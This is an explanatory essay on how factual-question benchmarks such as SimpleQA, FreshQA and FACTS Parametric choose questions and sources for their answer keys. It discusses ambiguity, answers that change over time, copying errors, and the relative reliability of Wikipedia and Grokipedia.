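# Source authority and time-sensitivity in grading factual answers

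## What it takes to grade a factual answer

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer factual questions fluently even when they are wrong. Developers call a confident false answer a hallucination. They measure how often models hallucinate with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with rules for scoring the responses. For factual questions, a response usually counts as correct if it matches a reference answer that someone wrote in advance. A benchmark's reference answers together make up its answer key.

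OpenAI released SimpleQA, a widely used benchmark of this kind, in October 2024. It holds 4,326 short questions on subjects from politics to television series. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built it and gives this as its first example: "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The award, given by a professional association of engineers, honours work on neural networks and related kinds of computing. The reference answer is Michio Sugeno, a Japanese researcher known for work on fuzzy sets.

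### From question to grade

An AI trainer, OpenAI's name for a person it hires to write and check data, wrote the item's question, found a web page that supported an answer, copied the answer and saved the link. Such a page is a source, as is any database or body from which somebody takes a reference answer. A second trainer answered the same question without seeing the first answer, and also saved links. A ChatGPT model compared the two answers, and OpenAI kept the question only if they agreed and the question met several rules about what it could ask.

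EvalScope's *SimpleQA*, a documentation page for software that runs benchmarks, reproduces the stored entry, which contains the question, the answer (Michio Sugeno) and four links. Two of the links go to Wikipedia's page on the award, one to an author page in IEEE's digital library, and one to IEEE's awards booklet for 2010. Wei and colleagues report that the first trainer supplied one link and the second up to three, so the second trainer probably went to the same Wikipedia page as the first and then looked further.

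Newer benchmarks follow the same steps, but a model does the first lookup. For part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests from Google, a Gemini model with search tools drafted the answers. Three people then independently checked each one and corrected the question, answer or link where a simple change was enough.

Every question in SimpleQA also had to be answerable as of December 31, 2023. The as-of date is the date at which an answer must be true to count as correct. It hardly matters for the Sugeno question, because the 2010 recipient stays the same. If the trainer had asked who received the award most recently, the grade would depend on the as-of date. Marios Polycarpou is correct as of the end of 2023, and Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton are correct as of the end of 2026.

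A model under test receives the question, without a list of options, and writes a response. A grader, which may be a person or a program, compares the response with the reference answer. SimpleQA uses an autograder, a language model prompted to grade responses. Its prompt explains the grades with examples and ends with blanks for the question, the reference answer and the response. The autograder returns a single letter as the grade. It receives neither the links nor any instruction to check whether the reference answer is true.

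### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

Wei and colleagues define three grades. For the Sugeno question they would work out roughly as follows, with invented responses:

| Grade | Definition | Example response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The response contains the whole reference answer and does not contradict it | "Michio Sugeno, for his work on fuzzy sets" |
| Incorrect | The response contradicts the reference answer, even in a hedged way | "I think it was John Hopfield" (the recipient in 2009) |
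| Not attempted | The response lacks some or all of the reference answer but does not contradict it | "I don't know; IEEE's website should have the name" |

The third grade, for declined questions, lets a developer distinguish a model that makes up answers from one that declines when it lacks the answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older, o4-mini, answered nearly every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Counting only correct answers puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

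How to turn three grades into one score is a further choice. Wei and colleagues use an F-score. With *c* correct responses, *i* incorrect and *n* not attempted, it is

F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*),

which is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among the questions that the model attempted. On this measure gpt-5-thinking-mini comes out at about 30% and o4-mini at about 24%, so the order reverses. The formula still leaves room for guesswork, since a model that is more than half sure of an answer always gains, on average, by giving it. Wei and colleagues therefore also describe a scheme with one point for a correct answer, none for declining and a penalty of *p* points for an error. At *p* = 9, a model must be right on more than 90% of its attempts to finish above zero. They concede that the size of the penalty is somewhat arbitrary. No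 encyclopedia can supply it, because it expresses how much worse an error is than silence.

Evaluators have since reported results in different ways. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced the benchmark to 1,000 cleaned questions and kept the three grades and the F-score. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the same 1,000 questions, reports only the percentage of correct answers on its *SimpleQA Verified* page. Since August 2026 it has also told every model that "This is a guessing game, not a test". Before that, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Across the models Epoch AI retested, the instruction cut the average rate of declining from 15% to under 1%. The questions and the key stayed the same, but the score now depends more on what a model can recall and much less on whether it will admit to not knowing.

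### Fact, record and reference answer

People can easily mistake the stored answer for the truth about the world. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) encourages this confusion when it defines a correct response as one that "fully contains the ground-truth answer without contradicting the reference answer". "Ground-truth answer" and "reference answer" refer to the same stored text, but the first term implies that the text is the truth.

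In Sugeno's case, the fact is that IEEE gave him the award for 2010. A record is what a particular source contains about the fact. IEEE (2010) printed his name in its awards booklet, with a citation for contributions to the theory of fuzzy sets. Wikipedia's editors list him under the same year, and an article about him in IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine (2023) also mentions the award. The reference answer is the two words "Michio Sugeno" in OpenAI's dataset.

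Here everything agrees, but a small error could change that. If a website's editor had typed John Hopfield's name on the line for 2010, the record would differ from the fact, and a trainer who copied it accurately would store a false reference answer. If the website was right but the trainer copied the wrong line, the record would match the fact, but the reference answer would match neither. In both cases the autograder would grade a model's response of "Michio Sugeno" as incorrect, despite following its instructions perfectly.

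A record can also mislead without anybody making a mistake. IEEE (2020) lists no Edison Medal recipient for 1964 because, according to a note in the list, the schedule changed that year from the date of selection to the date of presentation. The 1963 beside John R. Pierce's name therefore appears to be the year a committee chose him, while the years after 1964 are when recipients were given their medals. Anyone who uses the list to answer "who received the medal in 1963?" adopts that convention, probably without noticing.

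Slips in copying do occur. OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 randomly chosen SimpleQA questions, and the autograder marked 56 of the answers as wrong. Wei and colleagues went through all 56 by hand:

- In 15 cases the autograder had erred and the third trainer's answer was fine.
- In 7 cases the trainer had answered incompletely, for instance with a year where the question asked for a month and a year.
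- In 6 cases the trainer's answer contradicted the very page the trainer cited.
- The remaining 28 pointed to real faults in the questions or their reference answers, which is the basis for OpenAI's estimate that about 3% of the benchmark is flawed.

The third trainer made the six misreadings, so they are not errors in the key, but the people who wrote the key were doing the same work. When Haas and colleagues went back to the sources, they found reference answers that did not match them. Some dates were more specific than the question required, and others were not specific enough. They also found links that were dead or irrelevant to the question.

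The 3% figure can leave out errors in the web pages themselves, because the third trainer also relied on web pages and all three trainers could repeat the same error. For example, the copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, has an entry on the birth date of David Sweet, a Canadian politician, with four links. Two lead to his Wikipedia article, the third leads to DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and the fourth is the address of the Wikipedia article in encoded form. OpenAI required links to at least two different websites, and this entry has three, but they very likely carry the same record. The date may well be right, but the second trainer's agreement adds little reason to think so.

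### The appeal of a lookup

Despite these weaknesses, factual questions are attractive for testing AI systems because graders can usually agree on what counts as a correct answer. Two competent graders will give an essay different marks if they have different views of what makes an essay good. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) leaves aside tasks such as judging whether a poem or painting is beautiful, because beauty depends largely on social norms and personal sentiment, with no objective standard to verify against. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei, first author of the SimpleQA paper, puts objective truth first among the properties that make a task easy to train AI on, and explains it as "everyone agrees what good solutions are".

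The Sugeno question seems to meet this condition completely. A grader needs no opinion about fuzzy sets, and one who thinks the IEEE should have given the award to somebody else will still mark "Michio Sugeno" as correct. The same holds for a birth date or the score of a football match. When grading only requires looking something up, people who disagree about what a good answer sounds like can still accept the same result, and a company can report progress without defending its taste. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. Haas and colleagues add that models score almost perfectly on the same questions when they may use a search engine. They can then look up the answers, as the trainers did.

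Looking up an answer still requires someone to choose a source. In Sugeno's case the choice made no difference, because Wikipedia and IEEE agree. When sources differ, whoever chooses the source also chooses which response counts as correct. The problem is already visible in Wei's phrase "everyone agrees", which describes the people who judge an answer but not what they should do when they disagree. A designer who prefers an encyclopedia to a newspaper, or a government's register to a local historian, presumably has reasons, and those reasons are standards about whom to believe. Factual grading may therefore only move the grader's opinions to an earlier step, where they are harder to see, rather than remove them.

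The answer depends on what happens at each step, and the source is only one of them. The benchmark designer, meaning whoever picks the questions, the sources and the grading rules, has six decisions to make before a grade can exist:

1. **The question.** "Who received the award in 2010?" has one name for an answer. "Who deserved it?" does not.
2. **The source.** For Sugeno, the trainers used Wikipedia and IEEE's own publications.
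3. **Conflicts.** When two sources give different answers, the designer can prefer one, accept both or drop the question.
4. **Disputes.** On some matters, such as the name of a territory that two states claim, the parties recognise no common source that could settle the question.
5. **The date.** An answer that was true when a trainer copied it may be false when a model gives it.
6. **The match.** Somebody has to decide whether "Sugeno" without the first name is enough, and how far a number may stray from the one in the key.

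## Choosing questions that have one lasting answer

OpenAI's trainers had to write SimpleQA questions that met five conditions. A second trainer had to confirm the two that matter most for grading, which are that the question has only one answer and that the answer will not change. These rules help prevent grading errors. For example, if a question has two good answers and the key lists only one, the autograder will mark the other as incorrect.

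### SimpleQA's entry rules

The first condition is that a question must have what Wei and colleagues call "a single, indisputable answer". Trainers could not ask "where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet", because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right. They had to ask "which city" or "which company", and to replace "when" with "what year" or "what date". The facts in these examples are undisputed, so more specific wording removes the ambiguity completely. Other benchmarks have similar rules. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), for example, requires a single correct answer and puts any context the answer depends on, such as a version number, into the question.

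Second, the answer must not change over time. "Who is Meredith's partner in Grey's Anatomy" fails because the writers can give her a new partner in any season. The same question about Season 13 passes because the season fixes the time, though it doesn't settle what counts as a partner. Trainers could not fix a question by adding "as of 2023", which Wei and colleagues thought would make the dataset contrived. This restriction probably pushed trainers towards settled facts, such as past awards and dates of birth. Haas and colleagues counted 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, 2.7% of the benchmark. They blame the trainers' incentives, but such questions also fit the rules well.

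Third, the trainer had to link to a web page that supports the answer. This excludes facts that people know only from paper archives or from memory, even if those facts are certain. Fourth, the answer had to be correct as of the end of 2023.

The last condition is difficulty. The trainer graded responses from four OpenAI models and had to write a new question if none was incorrect. All four were versions of GPT-4 for most of the work, but towards the end OpenAI replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 so that the set would include some easier questions and small models would not all score near zero. Because OpenAI kept only questions that at least one of its models answered incorrectly, a SimpleQA score does not measure the share of ordinary facts that a model knows.

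Removing easy questions raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose that 3 of every 100 draft questions have a wrong reference answer, and that all four models correctly answer the same half of the rest. The filter removes that half but keeps nearly all the faulty questions, because a model that gives the true answer to one of them is marked wrong. The faulty share rises from 3% to almost 6%, so somebody has to check the questions again after this step.

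### The second trainer's judgement

While trainers were still writing questions, OpenAI used ChatGPT models to check for missing units, changeable answers and questions with several answers, and sent questions with these problems back for revision. Later, a second trainer answered each question independently and also said whether it had only a single, indisputable answer and whether that answer would stay the same over time. OpenAI dropped the question if either reply was no, even if the two trainers' answers matched. The required links to two website domains are a weaker safeguard because both sites can carry the same record, as they probably do for David Sweet's birth date.

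A trainer who answers "yes" to the first question is reporting only that they know of no other answer. One SimpleQA question asked what year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition, a fair in Vancouver, but it was shown there in both 2014 and 2015. Other faulty questions asked for the distance between two cities without specifying whether to drive or fly. Two trainers had given matching answers to such questions, and the second had called them indisputable. OpenAI found the faults only when it had a third trainer answer a sample of the questions.

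Questions written to have one answer fairly often fail to. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) used a language model to write questions from Wikipedia passages, with instructions that each have only one correct answer. The paper then searched Google for plausible alternatives and rejected 10.6% of the most direct questions as vague or as having several answers. Haas and colleagues found a similar rate in SimpleQA. They examined 1,218 questions that had passed all of OpenAI's checks and removed 145 (12%) because the questions were ambiguous or the sources disagreed. They had deliberately kept the hardest questions, so the set probably contained more than the usual share of faulty ones. Removing the 145 questions raised the F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0% to 56.5% with no change to the model.

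### FreshQA and FACTS Parametric

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions written by researchers and freelancers. It deliberately includes questions whose answers change, and the designers undertake to keep updating the answer key. They reviewed every question by hand and removed duplicates and "invalid questions", such as those that were "too easy or controversial". To limit the work of updating the key, they also left out questions whose answers would probably change more than once a week. A company's closing share price, for example, has an exact answer every day, but somebody would have to enter it every day.

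Saying whether an answer will change within a week requires a forecast. The answer to "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" can change every few hours during the Games and then stay the same for years. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) used language models to label 4,031 questions by how soon the answer would change. They classed 28% as questions where the timing depends on circumstances. Six graduate students checked a sample of 240, and their judgements of the timing matched the labels 76% of the time.

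FACTS Parametric, the part of Google's suite that tests how well models answer factual questions without searching, has stricter rules about time. *The FACTS Leaderboard* describes 2,104 questions that reflect what many users ask about. Each must ask about a fact that doesn't change or specify a date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?". Google excludes yes/no questions because a model can guess the answer. It also requires support from a "prevalent source", which in practice means Wikipedia. Google dropped any question for which annotators found no supporting Wikipedia page. It explains that practically every language model has trained on Wikipedia, so a wrong answer suggests that the model failed to recall something in its training data.

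| | SimpleQA | FreshQA | FACTS Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that change | Excluded | Included, up to about once a week | Excluded unless the question names a date |
| Supporting page | At least two website domains | A reputable website | Wikipedia |
| Difficulty | At least one of four OpenAI models wrong | Not "too easy" | All five of a set of open-weight models wrong |
| Disputes | Second trainer must call the answer indisputable | Not "controversial" | Annotators mark answers on disputed topics as inaccurate |

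Even with strict rules, some doubtful questions get into a benchmark. One of the examples that Google published from FACTS Parametric is "cristian mijares record", with the reference answer "59 wins, 9 losses, and 2 draws". The question doesn't give a date, so the answer will stay correct only if Mijares, a boxer, never fights again.

Designers also disagree about how long an answer must stay the same to count as lasting. For FACTS Search, another part of the suite, Google asked three raters whether an answer was likely to change in the next five years. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) told their annotators to treat most facts as established if they had not changed for 20 to 30 years. Their guidelines list the total area of Europe as lasting and the country with the longest railway as changeable.

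### How common the excluded questions are

People who type a question into a search engine do not follow these rules. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) examined 14,042 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. Paid workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to a question and reworded the question once for each answer. For the questions set aside for testing models, two workers did this independently and a third reviewed the results. More than half of those questions had at least two answers.

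One query asked in which season Meredith and Derek get married in Grey's Anatomy. They marry informally in Season 5 and legally in Season 7. Haas and colleagues include nearly the same question in their printed grading instructions, but add the word "legally", which leaves a single answer. Many people would not think to add it, because the ambiguity appears only when they look up the answer. In a sample of 100 items, the most common cause of ambiguity was an unclear reference to an event, at 39%, while dependence on time accounted for 13%.

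"More than half" probably overestimates how often people would disagree. Min and colleagues wanted workers to find as many answers as possible, and some of the readings are unlikely. The first Harry Potter film premiered in London on November 4, 2001 and reached cinemas on November 16. The workers' answers include both dates, but most people who ask when it came out presumably want the second. The workers also varied in what they found. When Min and colleagues compared the two workers' lists of answers, the overlap scored 61, where 100 means identical lists.

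In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) studied whether a question's answer depends on when or where it is asked. Three annotators marked each question yes, no or maybe, and at least two had to agree. Zhang and Choi estimate that about 16.5% of the questions in Natural Questions depend on time or place. Annotators marked 11% of questions as time-dependent when the answer was in a Wikipedia paragraph, and 42% when it was in a table. Many of the questions that depend on time or place also count as ambiguous in the study by Min and colleagues, so the 16.5% cannot simply be added to that study's figure for ambiguous questions.

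The 16.5% figure is probably too low as an estimate for the questions people actually ask. Zhang and Choi point out that annotators of older datasets often rejected place-dependent questions as ambiguous, so few were left to count. To get enough of them, Zhang and Choi had to delete place names from existing questions, which produced items such as "Where do we rank among the world's largest cities?" (first for Tokyo, third for Shanghai). Annotators can also miss that an answer depends on time. To recognize that "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?" is time-dependent, they have to know that the country moved its capital in 1997. Agreement on time-dependence was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

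Questions people ask chatbots may follow the rules even less often. Pletenev and colleagues collected queries from testers of an AI chat assistant and found that most had changeable answers, so they added 1,449 artificial questions with lasting answers to balance the set. When they ran a trained classifier over six older benchmarks, it labeled only about 10% of the questions as changeable on average.

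### How selection produces agreement

Suppose trainers draft 100 questions. Every competent person gives the same answer to 60 of them. The other 40 have two equally good answers, and each trainer picks one at random. Two trainers will agree on all of the 60 and on about 20 of the 40. If the designer keeps only these 80 questions, the two trainers agree on the whole benchmark, but about a quarter of its questions still have two good answers. A third trainer would contradict the key on about 10 of the 80, and so would a model that knew the subject perfectly and gave one answer to each question.

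OpenAI's yes/no questions should catch many of these cases, and the results suggest they do. The third trainer's answers matched the key on 94.4% of the sampled questions. For Natural Questions, whose questions were not selected for agreement in this way, Min and colleagues cite an average agreement of 49.2% between annotators, which they attribute largely to ambiguity. The gap between the two figures overstates the effect of selection, because the 49.2% comes from comparing strings of characters, which counts "Chamberlain, Wilt" and "Wilt Chamberlain" as a disagreement. Even so, some of SimpleQA's high agreement must come from OpenAI discarding questions.

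Two of FreshQA's designers graded the same 100 responses and agreed on 99% under a lenient standard and 96% under a strict one. They had an answer key, and they or their colleagues had already removed the controversial questions. Their agreement shows that they could apply their rules consistently to the remaining questions, but it gives little evidence of how they would have graded the ones removed.

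Designers therefore have to decide for themselves what counts as a dispute before grading starts, because they can't look this up in a source. Google told its annotators to mark an answer as inaccurate if the topic was disputed, with both supporting and contradicting information online. Taken literally, this rule would exclude the Moon landings, since some websites deny they happened. In practice, annotators must have ignored some contradictions and respected others, which meant judging whom to believe. SimpleQA fits Jason Wei's phrase "everyone agrees" partly because trainers removed questions they expected people to disagree on.

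### What a high score leaves out

The filter is still legitimate, provided nobody treats the results as a measure of accuracy on the kinds of questions it excludes. Dropping disputed questions also means the designer doesn't have to rule for one side. Wei and colleagues say they chose short questions with single answers because these make factuality much easier to measure, and they leave open whether a model that does well on them also writes accurate long answers.

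Designers who cannot keep updating an answer key also have a good practical reason to avoid time-sensitive questions. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked the reference answers to such questions in five older benchmarks against current information. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of those answers were out of date. One key still listed China as the most populous country. The percentages are approximate because the automatic search for current answers was right only about 90% of the time.

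The defence holds only if people read the score narrowly, because accuracy on lasting facts does not guarantee accuracy on changing ones. Zhang and Choi tested a system that looked up answers in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. It got 27% right when the answer had not changed since 2018 and 7% when it had. Using a 2021 copy raised the second figure only to 12%. Current models are far better at searching, so the size of that gap is out of date, but SimpleQA could not reveal such a gap in any model.

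A high SimpleQA score also doesn't show that a model notices ambiguous questions. The sensible response to one is often to ask what the user means, but SimpleQA grades a request for clarification as not attempted. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) presents a benchmark that keeps ambiguous questions to test whether models ask. This benchmark is filtered too, and it excludes "What was Joseph Fox's profession?" because nothing in the wording would prompt a normal assistant to ask which Joseph Fox.

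By design, SimpleQA does not test how a model handles disputed matters. A model could take one state's side on every contested border, and never mention that another state disagrees, without losing a point.

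## Choosing the source that supplies the answer

After choosing a question, a trainer needs a source for the answer, and the risk of error depends partly on the kind of fact. One SimpleQA question asks when the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade body for US record companies, certified Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* Gold. Wei and colleagues give October 23, 2018 as the reference answer. Another question asks when the Algerian painter Mohammed Racim was born. Haas and colleagues kept it in SimpleQA Verified, with June 24, 1896 as the reference answer.

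### Deciding sources and reporting sources

For the album, the RIAA is a deciding source because its declaration makes the answer true. An album has Gold status only once the RIAA grants it. The jury of the Spiel des Jahres, a German prize for the board game of the year, is also a deciding source. *The Settlers of Catan* won in 1995 because the jury chose it, and a critic who thinks the jury chose badly doesn't change which game won.

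A web page that gives Racim's birth date is a reporting source. It records the date but doesn't determine it, so an error on the page wouldn't change the day he was born.

A small change in a question's wording can determine whether a source settles the answer or is only evidence for it. The RIAA grants Gold status to albums that reach 500,000 units, counting both sales and streams. Its certificate settles when *Cry Pretty* was certified Gold, but is only evidence of when the album reached 500,000 units, and it comes rather late because a record company has to apply for it.

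An answer key can contain copying errors even when an organization decides the answer. IEEE can't be wrong about whom it chose for its award, but trainers often read about such decisions elsewhere, as they did on Wikipedia for Michio Sugeno.

### Hart's scorer

A deciding source can make mistakes, even though its answer is final. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point about courts in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Some lawyers held that the law is whatever the courts say it is, since nobody can overrule the highest court. Hart compared such a court to the official scorer of a game. At first the players keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, and sometimes they quarrel. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, but who has a duty to apply the same rule. If the scorer overlooks a goal, the goal doesn't count and nobody can appeal, but the scorer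 has still made a mistake.

Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The scorer can't be mistaken in that game, because there is no other rule to misapply. Shiner (2011) points out in *Hart on Judicial Discretion* that Hart accepted that judges have some discretion and denied only that they have this much.

Shiner also discusses a related distinction by the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Officials have discretion in one sense when no other official can review and reverse their decision, and in a stronger sense when the authority above them has set no standard for it. A sergeant told to pick the five most experienced men can pick the wrong five. A sergeant told to pick any five can still choose foolishly, but any five will satisfy the order. The RIAA resembles the first sergeant, because it has a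 threshold to apply and could certify an album that fell short of it. The Spiel des Jahres jury is closer to the second.

Elections are a harder case because officials both count votes and declare a winner. In the 2004 election for governor of Washington State, the first count put Dino Rossi ahead by 261 votes, and a machine recount cut his lead to 42. A hand recount then put Christine Gregoire ahead by 129, and she took office. At least two of the three counts must have been wrong, but they only measured how people voted, while the state's final certification decided who became governor. A judge later found that people had cast more than 1,600 illegal votes, but left the result in place. "Gregoire" is therefore the correct answer to "Who won the election?", although nobody knows exactly how many lawful votes each candidate received.

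A body can also withdraw its own decision. The Canadian sprinter Ben Johnson ran 100 metres in 9.83 seconds in August 1987, and the international athletics federation recognised the time as a world record. In 1989, after Johnson had admitted taking steroids, the federation voted to strike it out. A trainer writing in 1988 would have given 9.83 seconds as the men's world record at the end of 1987, but one writing now would give 9.93, even though the question names a fixed date. SimpleQA's ban on changeable answers would not have excluded this question in 1988, because no trainer could have foreseen the vote.

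A deciding source settles an answer in the key only if it has the power to decide the matter, and only until it changes its decision.

### Wikipedia as the default

In practice, trainers mostly use Wikipedia for both kinds of fact. Wei and colleagues report that Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, or 81%. Fandom.com, which hosts fan-written encyclopedias about television series and games, is second with 410 questions. British university websites, whose addresses end in ac.uk, are a source for 154, and the film database imdb.com for 121. These groups overlap because a question can have several links.

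The fan encyclopedias report on stories, which are an unusual kind of deciding source because a story itself determines what happens in it. One SimpleQA question asks how many years Burt, a character in the series *Severance*, worked in the Optics and Design department. The reference answer is 7. Haas and colleagues quote a model's response that the series never explicitly gives the number. Somebody would have to watch the episodes to find out which answer is right, but the autograder receives only the reference answer.

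Wikipedia is a reasonable place to start because it is free and covers an enormous range of subjects. It also keeps old versions of its articles, so a designer can usually check what a page contained on the day a trainer read it. Individual articles can be very accurate. Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports no errors in the 700-word Wikipedia article about himself in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026). He complains that the article dwells on trivial events and contains no criticism of his work, which would matter to a reader but not to a trainer looking for a date.

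### How Wikipedia's editors choose sources

Wikipedia requires that readers be able to check an article's contents against a reliable published source, and it forbids editors to add their own research. Even someone who witnessed an event can't add a detail about it until a suitable publisher has printed it. An answer that a trainer copies from Wikipedia therefore usually comes from a newspaper, book or database that some editor considered reliable.

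Wikipedia editors have recorded many of these judgements in the Perennial Sources list, which covers sources whose reliability they have often discussed. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) describes the list's groups as "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable", "deprecated" and "blacklisted". A low rating discourages editors from citing a source but doesn't always stop them. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that about one in five Wikipedia articles cited at least one "generally unreliable" source.

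The list also covers less than its reputation suggests, with only 880 domains. "Generally reliable" sources account for 12.7% of citations, "generally unreliable" ones for 2.9% and "blacklisted" ones for 0.04%. The other 84% or so go to sources that are deprecated, that editors could not agree on or that aren't on the list. For most citations, an individual editor chose the source and other editors let it stand.

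Publishers and campaigners have challenged Wikipedia's reliability ratings. In 2017 Wikipedia editors declared the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, generally unreliable because of poor fact-checking and sensationalism. The newspaper replied that in 2014 it had banned its journalists from using Wikipedia as their only source. In 2024 editors rated the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The league called this part of a campaign to discredit it. Dozens of Jewish organisations asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, to intervene, and the foundation answered that volunteer editors make these decisions.

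In 2025, Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, proposed abolishing its source blacklists, arguing that they shut out conservative views. Defenders reply that editors discuss sources in public and have also deprecated left-wing sites such as Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone. Those decisions show that editors don't judge sites by party alone, but they don't prove that editors apply the same standard to every source. Testing that would require a measure of accuracy independent of the editors.

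These disputes probably affect few SimpleQA answers, because highly rated and poorly rated newspapers usually print the same birth date. They matter more when outlets disagree about a political event. If only one outlet has a good rating, its version is the most likely to end up in the Wikipedia article and then in the answer key. The autograder then marks a model that gives the other version as incorrect, without any information about the vote among editors that led to this grade.

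### Grokipedia

A rival to Wikipedia could be useful to benchmark designers, since two independent reference works that agree are better evidence than one. Elon Musk, who has called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda", launched a rival called Grokipedia in October 2025 and promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". It is written by the language model Grok and began with 885,279 articles.

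However, Grokipedia is not independent of Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis collected nearly all of Grokipedia's articles in its first days and found that 56% carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice also contain copied passages. Both encyclopedias' articles on an Indian power station contain the ungrammatical fragment "Commissioned on 1996". Yet only about one in 100,000 of Grokipedia's citations links to Wikipedia or its sister sites. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) also describes the site as largely copying, rewriting or paraphrasing Wikipedia. A date that appears on both sites may therefore be only one record, as with Wikipedia and DBpedia.

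The sources that the two encyclopedias cite differ more than the text does:

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to "blacklisted" sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles with at least one "blacklisted" source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Musk's supporters could fairly object that Wikipedia was bound to do better because these categories come from its own editors. Triedman and Mantzarlis repeated the comparison with reliability scores that other researchers had built from several expert ratings of news sites. Sites in the upper part of that scale received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. The lowest-rated sites received only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times their share on Wikipedia. This only partly answers the objection,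 because the experts may share some of the editors' views. Triedman also works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, and states that he did this research independently of it.

Grokipedia has some advantages. Among its 100 most-cited domains, 19 are academic, compared with two for Wikipedia. Adair says it has details and context that Wikipedia lacks, and thinks it can add balance where an article needs it. A little evidence also supports Musk's complaint about political slant. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a study of 1,394 pairs of articles, summarises earlier work which found that both encyclopedias mostly frame politics from the left, with Grokipedia modestly further to the right. The earlier work appears to have covered only six pairs of articles, and a slanted article can still give correct dates.

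Grokipedia's biographical articles can contain many errors. Adair found two articles about himself. One mixes him up with a baseball player and manager of the same name who died in 2002. The other describes the right man and is labeled "fact-checked by Grok", but he counted 32 errors in it. Only seven of the 32 looked like pure inventions. Poor sources also cause errors. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta writes that her entry falsely accused her research team at Stanford of censoring 22 million tweets, and she traces the claim to the commentator Mike Benz. Adair and DiResta are good judges of errors in articles about themselves, but we can't learn much from their accounts about how common such errors are.

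Corrections were unreliable too. Readers submit them through a form, and Grok is supposed to review them. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that these reviews had stopped. The Indian news site ThePrint reports that the halt began around April 24 and that the two researchers could find no entry that had changed in the following three months. Adair reports that updates resumed in late September. A trainer who used the site that summer would have been reading the spring versions of its articles, with no notice that updates had stopped.

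### Contradictions inside Wikipedia

Choosing Wikipedia doesn't always determine the answer, because its articles sometimes contradict each other. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) estimated how often this happens in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. They randomly sampled 700 atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain a single piece of information, from a November 1, 2024 copy of English Wikipedia. Their system, CLAIRE, used a language model to search the rest of Wikipedia for contradictions and flagged 44 of the facts. People checked those 44 and confirmed that 23 were contradicted elsewhere in Wikipedia, which is 3.3% of the sample.

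Because the sample is small, the 99% confidence interval for the true share runs from 1.6% to 5.0%. Semnani and colleagues treat 3.3% as a lower bound, since CLAIRE can miss contradictions and nobody searched by hand for the ones it missed. It may have missed many. In a separate test on 478 facts, it scored a randomly chosen contradicted fact above a randomly chosen uncontradicted one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. CLAIRE ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a current model would probably find more contradictions.

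The 3.3% is not an error rate. When two articles disagree, the sampled fact may be the true one. A false statement isn't counted if nothing elsewhere contradicts it.

In one contradiction, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer says that Lúcio Costa, another Brazilian architect, was 29 in 1936. Costa's own article gives his date of birth as February 27, 1902, which makes him 34. The number was probably meant for Niemeyer, who turned 29 that December. Semnani and colleagues also assembled a larger collection of 331 contradictions, of which 55% were about numbers, including 23% where the figures differed by only one. Dates and numbers make up almost half of SimpleQA's answers, so its trainers were often copying the type of fact on which articles are most likely to contradict each other.

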